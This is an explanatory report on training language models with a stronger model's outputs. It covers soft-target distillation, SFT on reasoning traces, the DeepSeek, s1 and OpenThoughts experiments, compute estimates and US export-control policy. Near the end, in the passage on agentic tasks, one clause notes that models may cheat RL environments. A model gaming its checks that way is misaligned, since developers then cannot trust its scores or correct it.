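# Training on the Outputs of Frontier AI Models: How Far Distillation Can Replace Computing Power

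## How a model learns from another model's outputs

Distillation means training one AI model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the *teacher*. AI companies have long used it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their large models. It became a trade and security policy issue after US companies accused Chinese laboratories of using American models as teachers without permission, starting with OpenAI's allegation against DeepSeek.

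The companies sell access to their models through an *API*, an interface that sends a customer's prompt to a model on the company's computers and returns the answer. The customer never receives the *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, but can save the answers and train on them. This matters for US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China to slow its laboratories down. A laboratory that can train on a frontier model's answers might not need those chips.

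### The original method

Averaging the predictions of many neural networks improves accuracy, but running all of them for every user takes too much computing power. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) therefore trained one small network to reproduce the predictions of the large system, including the probabilities it gave to wrong answers. For example, a classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives almost all its probability to the right label, but it also gives a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". These small probabilities contain information about which things resemble each other that is missing from the label alone.

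In ordinary training such small probabilities have almost no influence, because they are so close to zero. Hinton and colleagues got round this with a *temperature*, $T$, in the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores (its *logits*) into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit for answer $i$, its probability is

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher $T$ flattens the distribution. Suppose the logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 6, 3 and 0. At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At $T=3$ they are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the difference between the two wrong answers has more effect on training.

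The student trains at the same high temperature, on a loss with two terms. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) it reads

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^{(T)}_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, P^{(T)}_{\text{student}}\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(y, P^{(1)}_{\text{student}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. The 2015 version uses cross-entropy instead, which differs from the divergence only by a constant that the student cannot change. The second term is the usual penalty for giving the correct label $y$ a low probability, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with much less weight on the correct labels than on the teacher's distribution. The factor $T^2$ offsets the effect of a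 higher temperature, which shrinks the gradients of the first term by a factor of $1/T^2$.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network, the student, made 146 when it trained alone and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20. A student trained without any images of 3s still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after a correction to a single bias term. It could only have learned to do this from the probability that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

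### What an API returns

A language model makes the same kind of prediction at each step. It gives a probability to every *token* (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, draws one, and adds it to the text. Anyone who holds the teacher's weights can record the full distribution and apply the loss above at each step, but most frontier models' APIs return only the tokens drawn.

Take the words "The flight was late because of the". A teacher might give 40% to "fog", 35% to "snow" and 15% to "strike", and the API returns "fog". As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, explain, the teacher's distribution then collapses to a target with 1 on the sampled token and 0 everywhere else, and the loss reduces to

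$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the teacher's answer. This is plain next-token training, exactly as on text by a human author. When the text consists of example answers, developers call it *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Nothing in the target tells the student that "snow" was nearly as good as "fog" and "banana" was absurd. Machine-learning researchers have a name for this missing part, "dark knowledge".

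So most of what is called distillation in the present dispute is not distillation in the 2015 sense. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, prefers the term "synthetic data" for it in his Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

How much the missing probabilities matter depends partly on how much text the student trains on. Averaged over many samples from the same prompt, the SFT loss equals the cross-entropy with the teacher's full distribution at $T=1$, so in principle an API customer could recover the distribution by sampling repeatedly. In practice, almost every token in a long answer follows text that occurs only once in the dataset, so the student sees one sampled token where access to the teacher's weights would have given it a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Hinton and colleagues observed that soft targets carry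 more information per example and give less noisy gradients, so a student can learn from less data. An API customer has to compensate for the lack of soft targets by buying more text.

A student model can still learn a great deal from text alone. Kim and Rush's *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) proposed having a trained machine-translation teacher translate the whole training set, then training the student on those translations so that it would imitate whole sentences. It proposed this even where the teacher's word-by-word probabilities were available. The early open chat models Alpaca and Vicuna used the same approach, according to *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A complete answer shows how the steps of a solution follow from each other. It shows more if it includes the *reasoning trace*, the step-by-step text that many models now write before the final answer. Many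 providers hide or summarise these traces, and fear of distillation is probably why Google's Gemini stopped showing them, according to Interconnects.

### The stages of training, and where a teacher comes in

Developers build a language model in stages, and a teacher model can help in most of them. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, is a good example because its developers published the data and recipe for every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The amounts below are for the version with 32 billion parameters (weights).

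| Stage | What the model trains on | Amount in Olmo 3 | Other models' part in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers, code | 5.5 trillion tokens | Little: the text is mostly natural |
| Mid-training | A smaller, richer mix of maths, code and question answering, then long documents | Two runs of 100 billion tokens, then 100 billion more | Some instruction data and reasoning traces |
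| SFT | Example answers to prompts | About 2.25 million examples | Reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | 200,000 pairs | Better answers from Qwen3 32B, worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts | About 105,000 prompts | Qwen3 32B as a judge, GPT-4.1 for rewriting |

The boundaries between training stages are loose. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places mid-training between pretraining and the later stages because its use of data and compute falls between theirs. *OctoThinker* (2025) lists large-scale synthetic data among the purposes of mid-training, so a teacher's text can enter well before SFT. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own attempts and gets a reward for the good ones. Text written by the model being trained is *on-policy*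 data, and text from any other source is *off-policy*.

A teacher model can most directly supply worked answers. For programming problems, the Olmo team had QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, write up to 16 solutions to each, and kept those that passed test cases from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. An API can supply such solutions, except for any reasoning the provider hides. Imitation stops helping at some point, though. When the team took a 7-billion-parameter development model that had already been through SFT and trained it further with SFT on traces from Qwen3 32B, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. The same traces helped when the team paired each with an answer from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B and trained the model to prefer the better one, which raised the average to 72.9. Both answers in each pair are plain text, so an API could supply them too.

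A teacher model can also grade the student's outputs. In Olmo 3's RL stage, programs checked the mathematics and ran the code, but no program can check an open-ended chat reply, so Qwen3 32B scored each one between 0 and 1. Any chat model behind an API can do this if prompted for a score, and Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude models this way.

Using a strong model to clean and rewrite training data attracts less attention. The Olmo team had GPT-4.1 rewrite chat examples for clarity and extract reference answers from them. Interconnects describes most distillation as this kind of work, in which a developer uses many tokens from a strong model to produce a few good training tokens. API access is enough for this, and the student need not copy the teacher's own answers.

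In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's own text token by token. The developer needs the probability the teacher would have given to each token the student wrote, which an API that returns only the teacher's own words does not provide. The method addresses a weakness of SFT that researchers call exposure bias. During SFT the student always continues text that the teacher began well, but in use it has to continue its own text, mistakes included, and the errors compound over a long answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares SFT on a teacher's text to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games pass through positions a novice will rarely reach.

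Two methods partly get around this. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a second network to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewarded the student when the network could not tell them apart. Chen and colleagues used less computation by collecting the student's answers only once, before training, and then training the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. Both teams used the closed model GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and needed only its text. The second method assumes that the student's answers are nearly always worse than the teacher's. That assumption is safe for the students in the experiment, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, but less safe for a laboratory whose own model is already close to the frontier.

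Companies that own both the teacher and the student don't have this problem, and they distil routinely. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of the Chinese models Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all used on-policy distillation in the later stages of training. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also lists OpenAI's "mini" models and some of Meta's Llama 4 models as distilled. Anthropic wrote that frontier laboratories "routinely distill their own models to create smaller, cheaper versions" in the same statement that accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. The dispute is therefore about authorisation. *Unauthorised distillation* breaks the teacher's terms of service or access rules, but the training that follows may be the same as what the teacher's owner does in-house.

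### Computing power and the case for withholding chips

Developers measure the computing power that goes into a model, its *compute*, in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule of thumb for the cost of training. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes $2N$ operations for $N$ parameters. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. For $D$ training tokens this gives

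$$C \approx 6ND$$

Pretraining Olmo 3 took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 32 billion parameters × 5.5 trillion tokens). According to Interconnects, its SFT dataset held about 20 billion tokens. The team trained on it twice, which comes to about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the pretraining compute. Training on a teacher's text therefore takes relatively little compute, but the student's owner still needs a pretrained model to start from.

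The owner saves on work that this sum leaves out. Generating the text takes roughly $2N$ operations per token for a teacher of $N$ parameters, and with an API that work runs on the seller's chips. The amount can be large. According to Interconnects, the Olmo team used millions of GPU-hours on a public supercomputer, as well as cloud credits, to make synthetic data. The 56 days of training on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips come to about 1.4 million GPU-hours, although hours on different machines are not strictly comparable. The essay accordingly calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute". The teacher's text also depends on the compute used to develop the teacher, including the failed attempts. Epoch AI finds that most of the compute spending at AI laboratories goes to experiments, and a customer who buys the answers pays for these only through the price.

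Compute denial is the strategy of slowing a rival's AI by restricting its access to advanced chips. The argument for it has three steps:

1. Capability needs compute.
2. Compute on that scale needs advanced chips.
3. A government can withhold the chips.

There is good evidence linking capability to compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's error in predicting text falls as a power law in training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%. The trend held over many orders of magnitude. Prediction error is only a proxy for what a model can do, but Epoch AI looked at the companies themselves and also concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. It reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

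Developers need advanced chips because training takes so much computing power. Even Olmo 3, a small model by frontier standards, took about a thousand H100s for eight weeks. Governments can withhold chips because they are physical goods that customs officers can stop, but Epoch AI points out that Chinese laboratories may smuggle them or rent them through the cloud, and that China's own chip industry may catch up in the longer run.

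Distillation challenges the claim that a laboratory needs compute to gain a capability, because another laboratory can supply the compute needed to develop it. A laboratory short of chips can let a richer competitor work out how to make a model reason or use tools, then buy examples of that model's outputs. According to Interconnects, gaining access to a forbidden API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of GPUs and setting them up.

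Two things limit how far distillation can make up for a lack of compute. First, the leading companies distil too, so the method narrows a compute gap only to the extent that it helps the laboratory with less compute more than the one with more. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it makes up for part of a tenfold gap, but not all of it. Second, the best models now need RL on a large scale, and a student in RL has to learn from its own attempts, which another model can't write for it. Producing those attempts also takes most of the compute. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that in the RL stage of their 32-billion-parameter model, generating text took about five times as much compute as the training itself. After the first release, they continued their best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and stopped for lack of compute while the model was still improving.

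## Experiments on how much a student model gains

When one company accuses another of distillation, outsiders rarely know what data the student model was trained on, but researchers have run experiments in which the teacher, the data and the student are all known. In experiments from 2023, student models trained on a stronger model's answers imitated its style but gained little of its ability. Since 2025, student models whose training data included reasoning traces have gained far more, at least in mathematics, programming and science.

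### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, several groups trained open models on the outputs of OpenAI's systems. The best known were Alpaca, from Stanford University, and Vicuna, whose developers claimed it had 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that many people in the technology industry came to believe closed models would soon have no advantage.

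Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that belief by training student models on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had posted online. The students were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

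However, on standard tests of knowledge, programming and factual recall, the same students did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse. Starting from a larger base model improved their scores, but training on more ChatGPT text did not. The scores below are for Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Student | Before training | After broad ChatGPT conversations | After 6,000 questions like those in the test |
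|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The crowd workers had been judging style. Raters without expert knowledge saw confident, well-organised answers and missed the mistakes. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81% of the time, compared with 83% for a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. In one example, a student model explained a reinforcement learning algorithm using the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

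Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning on perhaps a thousandth as much text mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge. Fine-tuning can even do harm, because a student trained on correct answers to questions its pretraining didn't cover may learn to guess confidently.

The last column of the table shows an exception. ChatGPT generated those 6,000 questions and answers from ten examples, and training on them closed more than half of the gap between the 13-billion-parameter student and ChatGPT on this one test. So even in 2023 a student could learn a narrow skill from a small, machine-written dataset. The team thought that matching ChatGPT across a wide range of tasks would require an enormous and far more varied dataset, or a better base model.

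### Why reasoning traces changed the result

Gemini, Alibaba's QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 later showed users their long reasoning traces. This made it possible to train small models on the traces of larger ones, as Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenThoughts*.

A trace teaches something that a bare answer does not. A student trained on the question of who played the medical examiner in *Hawaii Five-0*, with the answer "Masi Oka", learns one fact, which doesn't help it with the next question. A trace for a mathematics problem might set up an equation, try some small cases, find a contradiction, go back and check the result another way. A well-pretrained student can already do most of these steps separately, but it lacks the habit of combining them and continuing until the answer is sound. That habit is useful on other problems too. It is closer to a style than to knowledge, and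 the Berkeley experiment had already found that style transfers well.

Longer answers also let the student do more computation on each problem. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares R1 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not write long reasoning traces, on mathematics contests held in 2024. GPT-4o solved 24.7% of the problems using an average of 711 tokens each, while R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793. Taking a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than R1 but hardly improved the score, because each attempt started afresh and could not correct the one before. A student that has learned to write long traces gets the same benefit as R1, but part of the gain requires extra computing power every time the model answers a question.

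The students in the 2025 experiments began as much stronger base models than LLaMA, and those experiments mostly test reasoning, while the 2023 ones tested factual recall more. Comparing the two sets of results therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the change in traces.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek released six distilled students alongside R1 in January 2025. Four started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two from Meta's Llama 3 models. All six trained on the same 804,745 examples, with an average length of 5,355 tokens. About 600,000 of these contained reasoning, mostly on mathematics and code. To make them, DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 answer each prompt several times, and kept only the correct and readable answers. The rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and the like. (Where R1's own training data came from is a separate dispute.)

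The students received two or three passes of SFT on this data and no RL. According to a note in Epoch AI's newsletter, they were also trained on the teacher's token probabilities, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes only fine-tuning on sampled text. Using only sampled text makes the experiment more relevant to the present dispute, because an API customer can do the same whenever the provider shows the reasoning.

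The paper tested the students on four benchmarks:

- AIME 2024: 30 problems from a contest for strong American high-school students.
- MATH-500: 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty.
- GPQA Diamond: 198 multiple-choice questions in science at PhD level. Guessing scores 25%.
- LiveCodeBench: programming problems.

The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over repeated attempts.

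| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
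| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, RL only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within about 7 points of its teacher on AIME and 3 on MATH-500. It fell further short on GPQA, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge as well as reasoning. The smallest student's results were even more uneven. It easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics, but it scored only 9 points above guessing on GPQA and solved about half as many programming problems as GPT-4o.

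The "RL only" row shows how well the student learned to reason without a teacher. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, so the model made over five million attempts in total. It still scored about 26 points lower than the distilled version on AIME and 17 points lower on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek concluded that distillation improves a small model more and takes less computing power, but that going beyond human intelligence may still need stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

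The result applies to one RL recipe from the early days of reasoning models, so it probably understates how much RL alone could improve such a model now. It also doesn't count the teacher's training as part of the compute used for distillation.

### How many examples a student needs

Around the same time, a Stanford-led group looked for the smallest dataset that would work (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *s1*). They collected 59,029 questions and bought answers with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini API. They dropped questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already solve, then picked 1,000 from 50 fields, favouring those with long traces. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

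The student's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024, from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond. The researchers then raised the AIME score to 56.7% without further training. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, they suppressed the stop signal and added the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work. The teacher scored 60% on AIME.

These numbers are imprecise because the test has only 30 problems and the model attempted each one once. The rise from 26.7% to 50.0% means it solved 15 problems instead of 8. The choice of examples also made a large difference. A random 1,000 from the same pool gave 36.7%, while all 59,000 gave 53.3%, one problem more than the chosen 1,000 in the team's matched comparison. Training on all 59,000 took over fifty times as much computing power as training on the chosen 1,000.

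A grading model judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest on purpose because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. They suggest that the base model had been trained on a lot of reasoning during pretraining, and that the 1,000 examples only activated an ability it already had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which builds on the same experiment, treats this as established and says that the ability is latent in the pretrained weights.

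That explanation fits the s1 results but is incomplete, because students keep improving with far more data. DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on 800 times as many examples, scored 72.6% on AIME. The OpenThoughts project, an open effort by several universities and companies, found the same pattern with smaller students. Its four successive 7-billion-parameter models trained on 17,000, 114,000, 1 million and 1.2 million examples, and scored 14.3%, 29.3%, 60.7% and 69.0% on AIME 2024. The recipes also improved from one model to the next, so the gains are not all due to the amount of data, but Guha and colleagues found that scores still rose with more data when they held the recipe fixed.

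### Which teacher works best

The OpenThoughts team ran more than 1,000 experiments for the last of those models. In a typical experiment, they changed one step of the recipe, made 31,600 examples, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and tested the trained model on eight benchmarks.

Some findings would be useful to anyone who buys training data through an API:

- Asking the teacher for 16 answers to each question worked about as well as asking 16 times as many questions, so a developer can build a large dataset from a modest number of prompts.
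- Drawing questions from one or two good sources worked better than mixing many.
- No method of filtering out wrong answers gave a significant improvement, which agrees with the result from s1.

Their most surprising result was that students learned more from QwQ-32B than from R1, even though R1 was clearly better on several tests. R1 led by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. When trained on mathematics questions, QwQ-32B's students averaged 44.2 across all eight benchmarks, against 41.6 for R1's and 30.6 for those of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. With programming questions, the averages were 44.2, 42.3 and 29.0.

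One possible reason is that QwQ and the student both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, which may have made QwQ's text easier for the student to learn from. The team compared only three teachers, all with open weights, so the result is not direct evidence about Claude or GPT models. But it fits the experience of other open projects. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert reports that both OpenThoughts and Olmo have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected one. The s1 team had more success changing teachers. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), it replaced Gemini's traces with R1's for its follow-up model, s1.1, which the team describes as the better model.

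With QwQ as the teacher, the final OpenThoughts model beat DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter student by an average of 12.4 points over 12 benchmarks. Part of that lead may come from how the OpenThoughts team ran the tests. The team measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2% on GPQA Diamond, but DeepSeek had reported 49.1%. Using DeepSeek's figure would cut the lead on that benchmark from about 20 points to about 5.

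### What the last step costs

The rule of thumb $C \approx 6ND$ gives the cost of these experiments. DeepSeek's examples came to about 4.3 billion tokens, so one pass over them with a 32-billion-parameter student takes

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (4.3 \times 10^{9}) \approx 8 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Alibaba gave the pretraining data of Qwen2.5 as about 18 trillion tokens. Pretraining the same model therefore took about

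$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (18 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is over 4,000 times as much. DeepSeek made two or three passes, but even three passes used less than 0.1% as much compute as pretraining.

Making the examples was cheap as well. By DeepSeek's figures, it took 5,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The RL run for R1-Zero, an earlier model that supplied the reasoning for R1's first training examples, took 101,000 hours, and the rest of R1's training took 41,000. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the total is $294,000. Training DeepSeek-V3, whose base model was the starting point for R1, had already cost $5.6 million, also calculated from rental prices.

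The student scored close to its teacher, but their base models had taken similar amounts of computing power to train. DeepSeek-V3, the teacher's base, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than Alibaba used for the student's base. The 32-billion-parameter student was able to learn so much from 4.3 billion tokens because Alibaba had already done this pretraining.

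The last step therefore takes much less computing power than training the base model. A laboratory can avoid training a base model by downloading one with open weights, as DeepSeek did, but that base limits how good the student can become. The gap between the small and large students in DeepSeek's table shows how much the base matters. A laboratory that wants to match a frontier model's general ability needs a base of nearly the same quality, which it cannot buy through an API.

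Olmo 3 shows the same imbalance in calendar time. The first version of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 of those days on pretraining and the two stages that followed it, and the other 9 on SFT, preference tuning and RL, although they ran each of these last three several times with different settings.

### Epoch AI's estimate of the saving

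A final training step that takes little compute is still very useful if it lets a laboratory reach a given level with a smaller pretraining run. The usual measure is the *compute multiplier*, the factor by which a method reduces the compute needed for a given capability. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated from three cases that distillation offers a several-fold multiplier for broad ability, but it called the evidence patchy.

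The first was DeepSeek's set of distilled Qwen models. Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach their scores severalfold on GPQA Diamond and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch AI did not trust either figure as a guide to general ability, because both depend heavily on the choice of benchmark.

The second was Olmo 3, which roughly matched the best open models of its size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Olmo 3.1 Think, a later version with more RL, scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, against 80.8% for Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. It was 7 points ahead of Qwen3 on AIME 2025 but 10 points behind on GPQA Diamond, where it scored 57.5%. Distillation was only one part of the Olmo recipe, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

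The third case was OpenAI's "mini" models, which, judging by their speed, may have several times fewer parameters than their teacher models. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model does noticeably worse on some benchmarks.

These cases measure slightly different things, since one saves training tokens ($D$) and another saves parameters ($N$). Under the formula $C \approx 6ND$, a sixfold cut in either one cuts compute sixfold only if the other stays the same, and OpenAI has not published the number of training tokens for its mini models. OpenAI also had full access to its teacher models, so the third case is weaker evidence about unauthorised distillation than about distillation in general.

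Epoch AI attached four caveats to its estimate:

1. Distillation works less well as the student gets smaller. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.
2. Distilled models may do better on the benchmarks their developers aimed at than they do in general. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do worse at recalling facts.
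3. Frontier companies could keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers.
4. Distillation is unlikely to account for all of a model's reasoning ability, because developers usually also need large-scale RL, with the environments to run it in.

The second caveat fits a wider pattern, in which distillation saves far more computing power on narrow skills than on broad ability. Competition mathematics draws on a limited set of methods, so several hundred thousand worked solutions can show a student model most of them many times. General knowledge consists of a huge number of separate facts, and learning one barely helps the student learn the next. The Berkeley team found this pattern in 2023, when training on 6,000 questions raised the student's score on one test, while training on tens of thousands of general conversations lowered it.

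The multiplier exaggerates the difference because it compares the distilled model with an ordinary model that reaches the same score through pretraining alone. If pretraining raises scores on competition mathematics only slowly, an ordinary model would need a vast amount of extra compute to gain ten points, and a student that gains ten points from a few billion tokens appears to have saved all of it. The gain is real, but it would be wrong to multiply a laboratory's whole computing budget by the same factor.

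### Whether reinforcement learning makes the teacher less important

Lambert makes a fuller version of Epoch AI's fourth caveat. He argues that distillation is becoming less important in the later stages of training. It matters mainly in SFT and mid-training, where traces from a stronger model give the student its first reasoning behaviour. SFT accounted for most of the improvement over the base model when RL was a small part of the process. Now, in his account, the first SFT dataset is only a starting point, after which developers generate and filter more data and then improve the model with extensive RL. He also doubts that laboratories gain much from using the strongest models as graders during RL, because the grades are noisy and the cost is too high.

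Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra also distils from other models, went further in a June 2026 post, writing that cutting Chinese laboratories off from US models would not slow them down much. In his view, distilled data serves mostly as a *cold start*, a first set of examples that gets a model reasoning before RL begins, and the large gains come from RL on problems with checkable answers. He argues that Chinese companies could pay human experts at home to write out their reasoning, as Western companies do, but use other companies' models because that is much cheaper and quicker.

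Millidge accepts that RL needs some early success to build on. The reason is clear from the method DeepSeek used, which has the model try each question $G$ times and compares the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ within that group. Attempt $i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are the same, no attempt stands out and the model learns nothing about how to solve that question. With a success rate of $p$ per attempt, the chance of at least one success in a group of 16 is $1-(1-p)^{16}$. That is about 1.6% when $p$ is 0.1%, and about 56% when $p$ is 5%. A cold start that raises the success rate from the first figure to the second makes about 35 times as many groups useful, for the same amount of computing.

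DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a cold start, applying RL directly to the V3 base model. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, just short of the 79.8% that R1 reached later. Its output mixed languages and was hard to read, but it had learned to reason without a set of worked examples. This is Millidge's main evidence, and it supports his argument well for a large, strong base model.

The cold start was still very effective. For R1, DeepSeek went back to the same base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples made by cleaning up R1-Zero's reasoning. This raised the AIME score to 59.0% before any further RL, and the next round of RL raised it to 74.0%. R1-Zero was in effect a teacher for R1, and a few thousand examples were enough to transfer most of a gain that had taken R1-Zero 101,000 GPU-hours.

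Smaller models depend more on a teacher. In DeepSeek's early trials, RL alone did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and it left the 32-billion-parameter Qwen far behind the distilled version of the same model. The comparisons in *OpenThoughts* also suggest that RL had not overtaken distillation, at least for small models in 2025. Two groups had applied RL to DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter student, which raised its average over the 12 benchmarks from 42.9 to 52.9 in one case and 51.6 in the other. The OpenThoughts model reached 55.3 with better distilled data and no RL.

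R1-Zero may also not have been fully independent of other models' outputs. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out earlier exposure to long reasoning traces, it ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before the first reasoning model came out. After RL, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. So RL can produce reasoning without leaked traces, though this small model scored far below R1-Zero.

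The evidence supports the claim that a well-equipped laboratory can do without a teacher, but gives less support to the claim that doing so would take little extra compute. Millidge's fallback is to have the model try each problem many times and train on its own successes, which he describes as somewhat inefficient in compute. That is a minor drawback unless the company is short of chips. None of these experiments measures how much extra compute would be needed at the scale of a current frontier model.

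A teacher should help most on tasks where the student almost always fails. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which US laboratories are far ahead. A laboratory entering such a field could collect prompts, have a frontier model answer them and use the answers for a first round of SFT.

Agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, add another difficulty. Most of the scores above come from single questions with short answers that a program can check. To train an agent with RL, a developer needs environments, such as a simulated website or a software project with tests, in which the model can act and its success can be checked. Lambert says that prompts with carefully designed environments are among the hardest things to get, and Millidge counts the variety of environments and their resistance to cheating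 by the model among the real bottlenecks in RL. A developer can train a student on a teacher's transcript of one way to complete a task, but still has to build the environment to train the student with RL.

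## DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's allegation

Unlike in the experiments above, nobody outside DeepSeek knows which teacher, if any, R1 learned from, though R1 is the model that made distillation a political issue. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, and anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3 at only $5.6 million. US technology shares fell sharply, and within days OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs.

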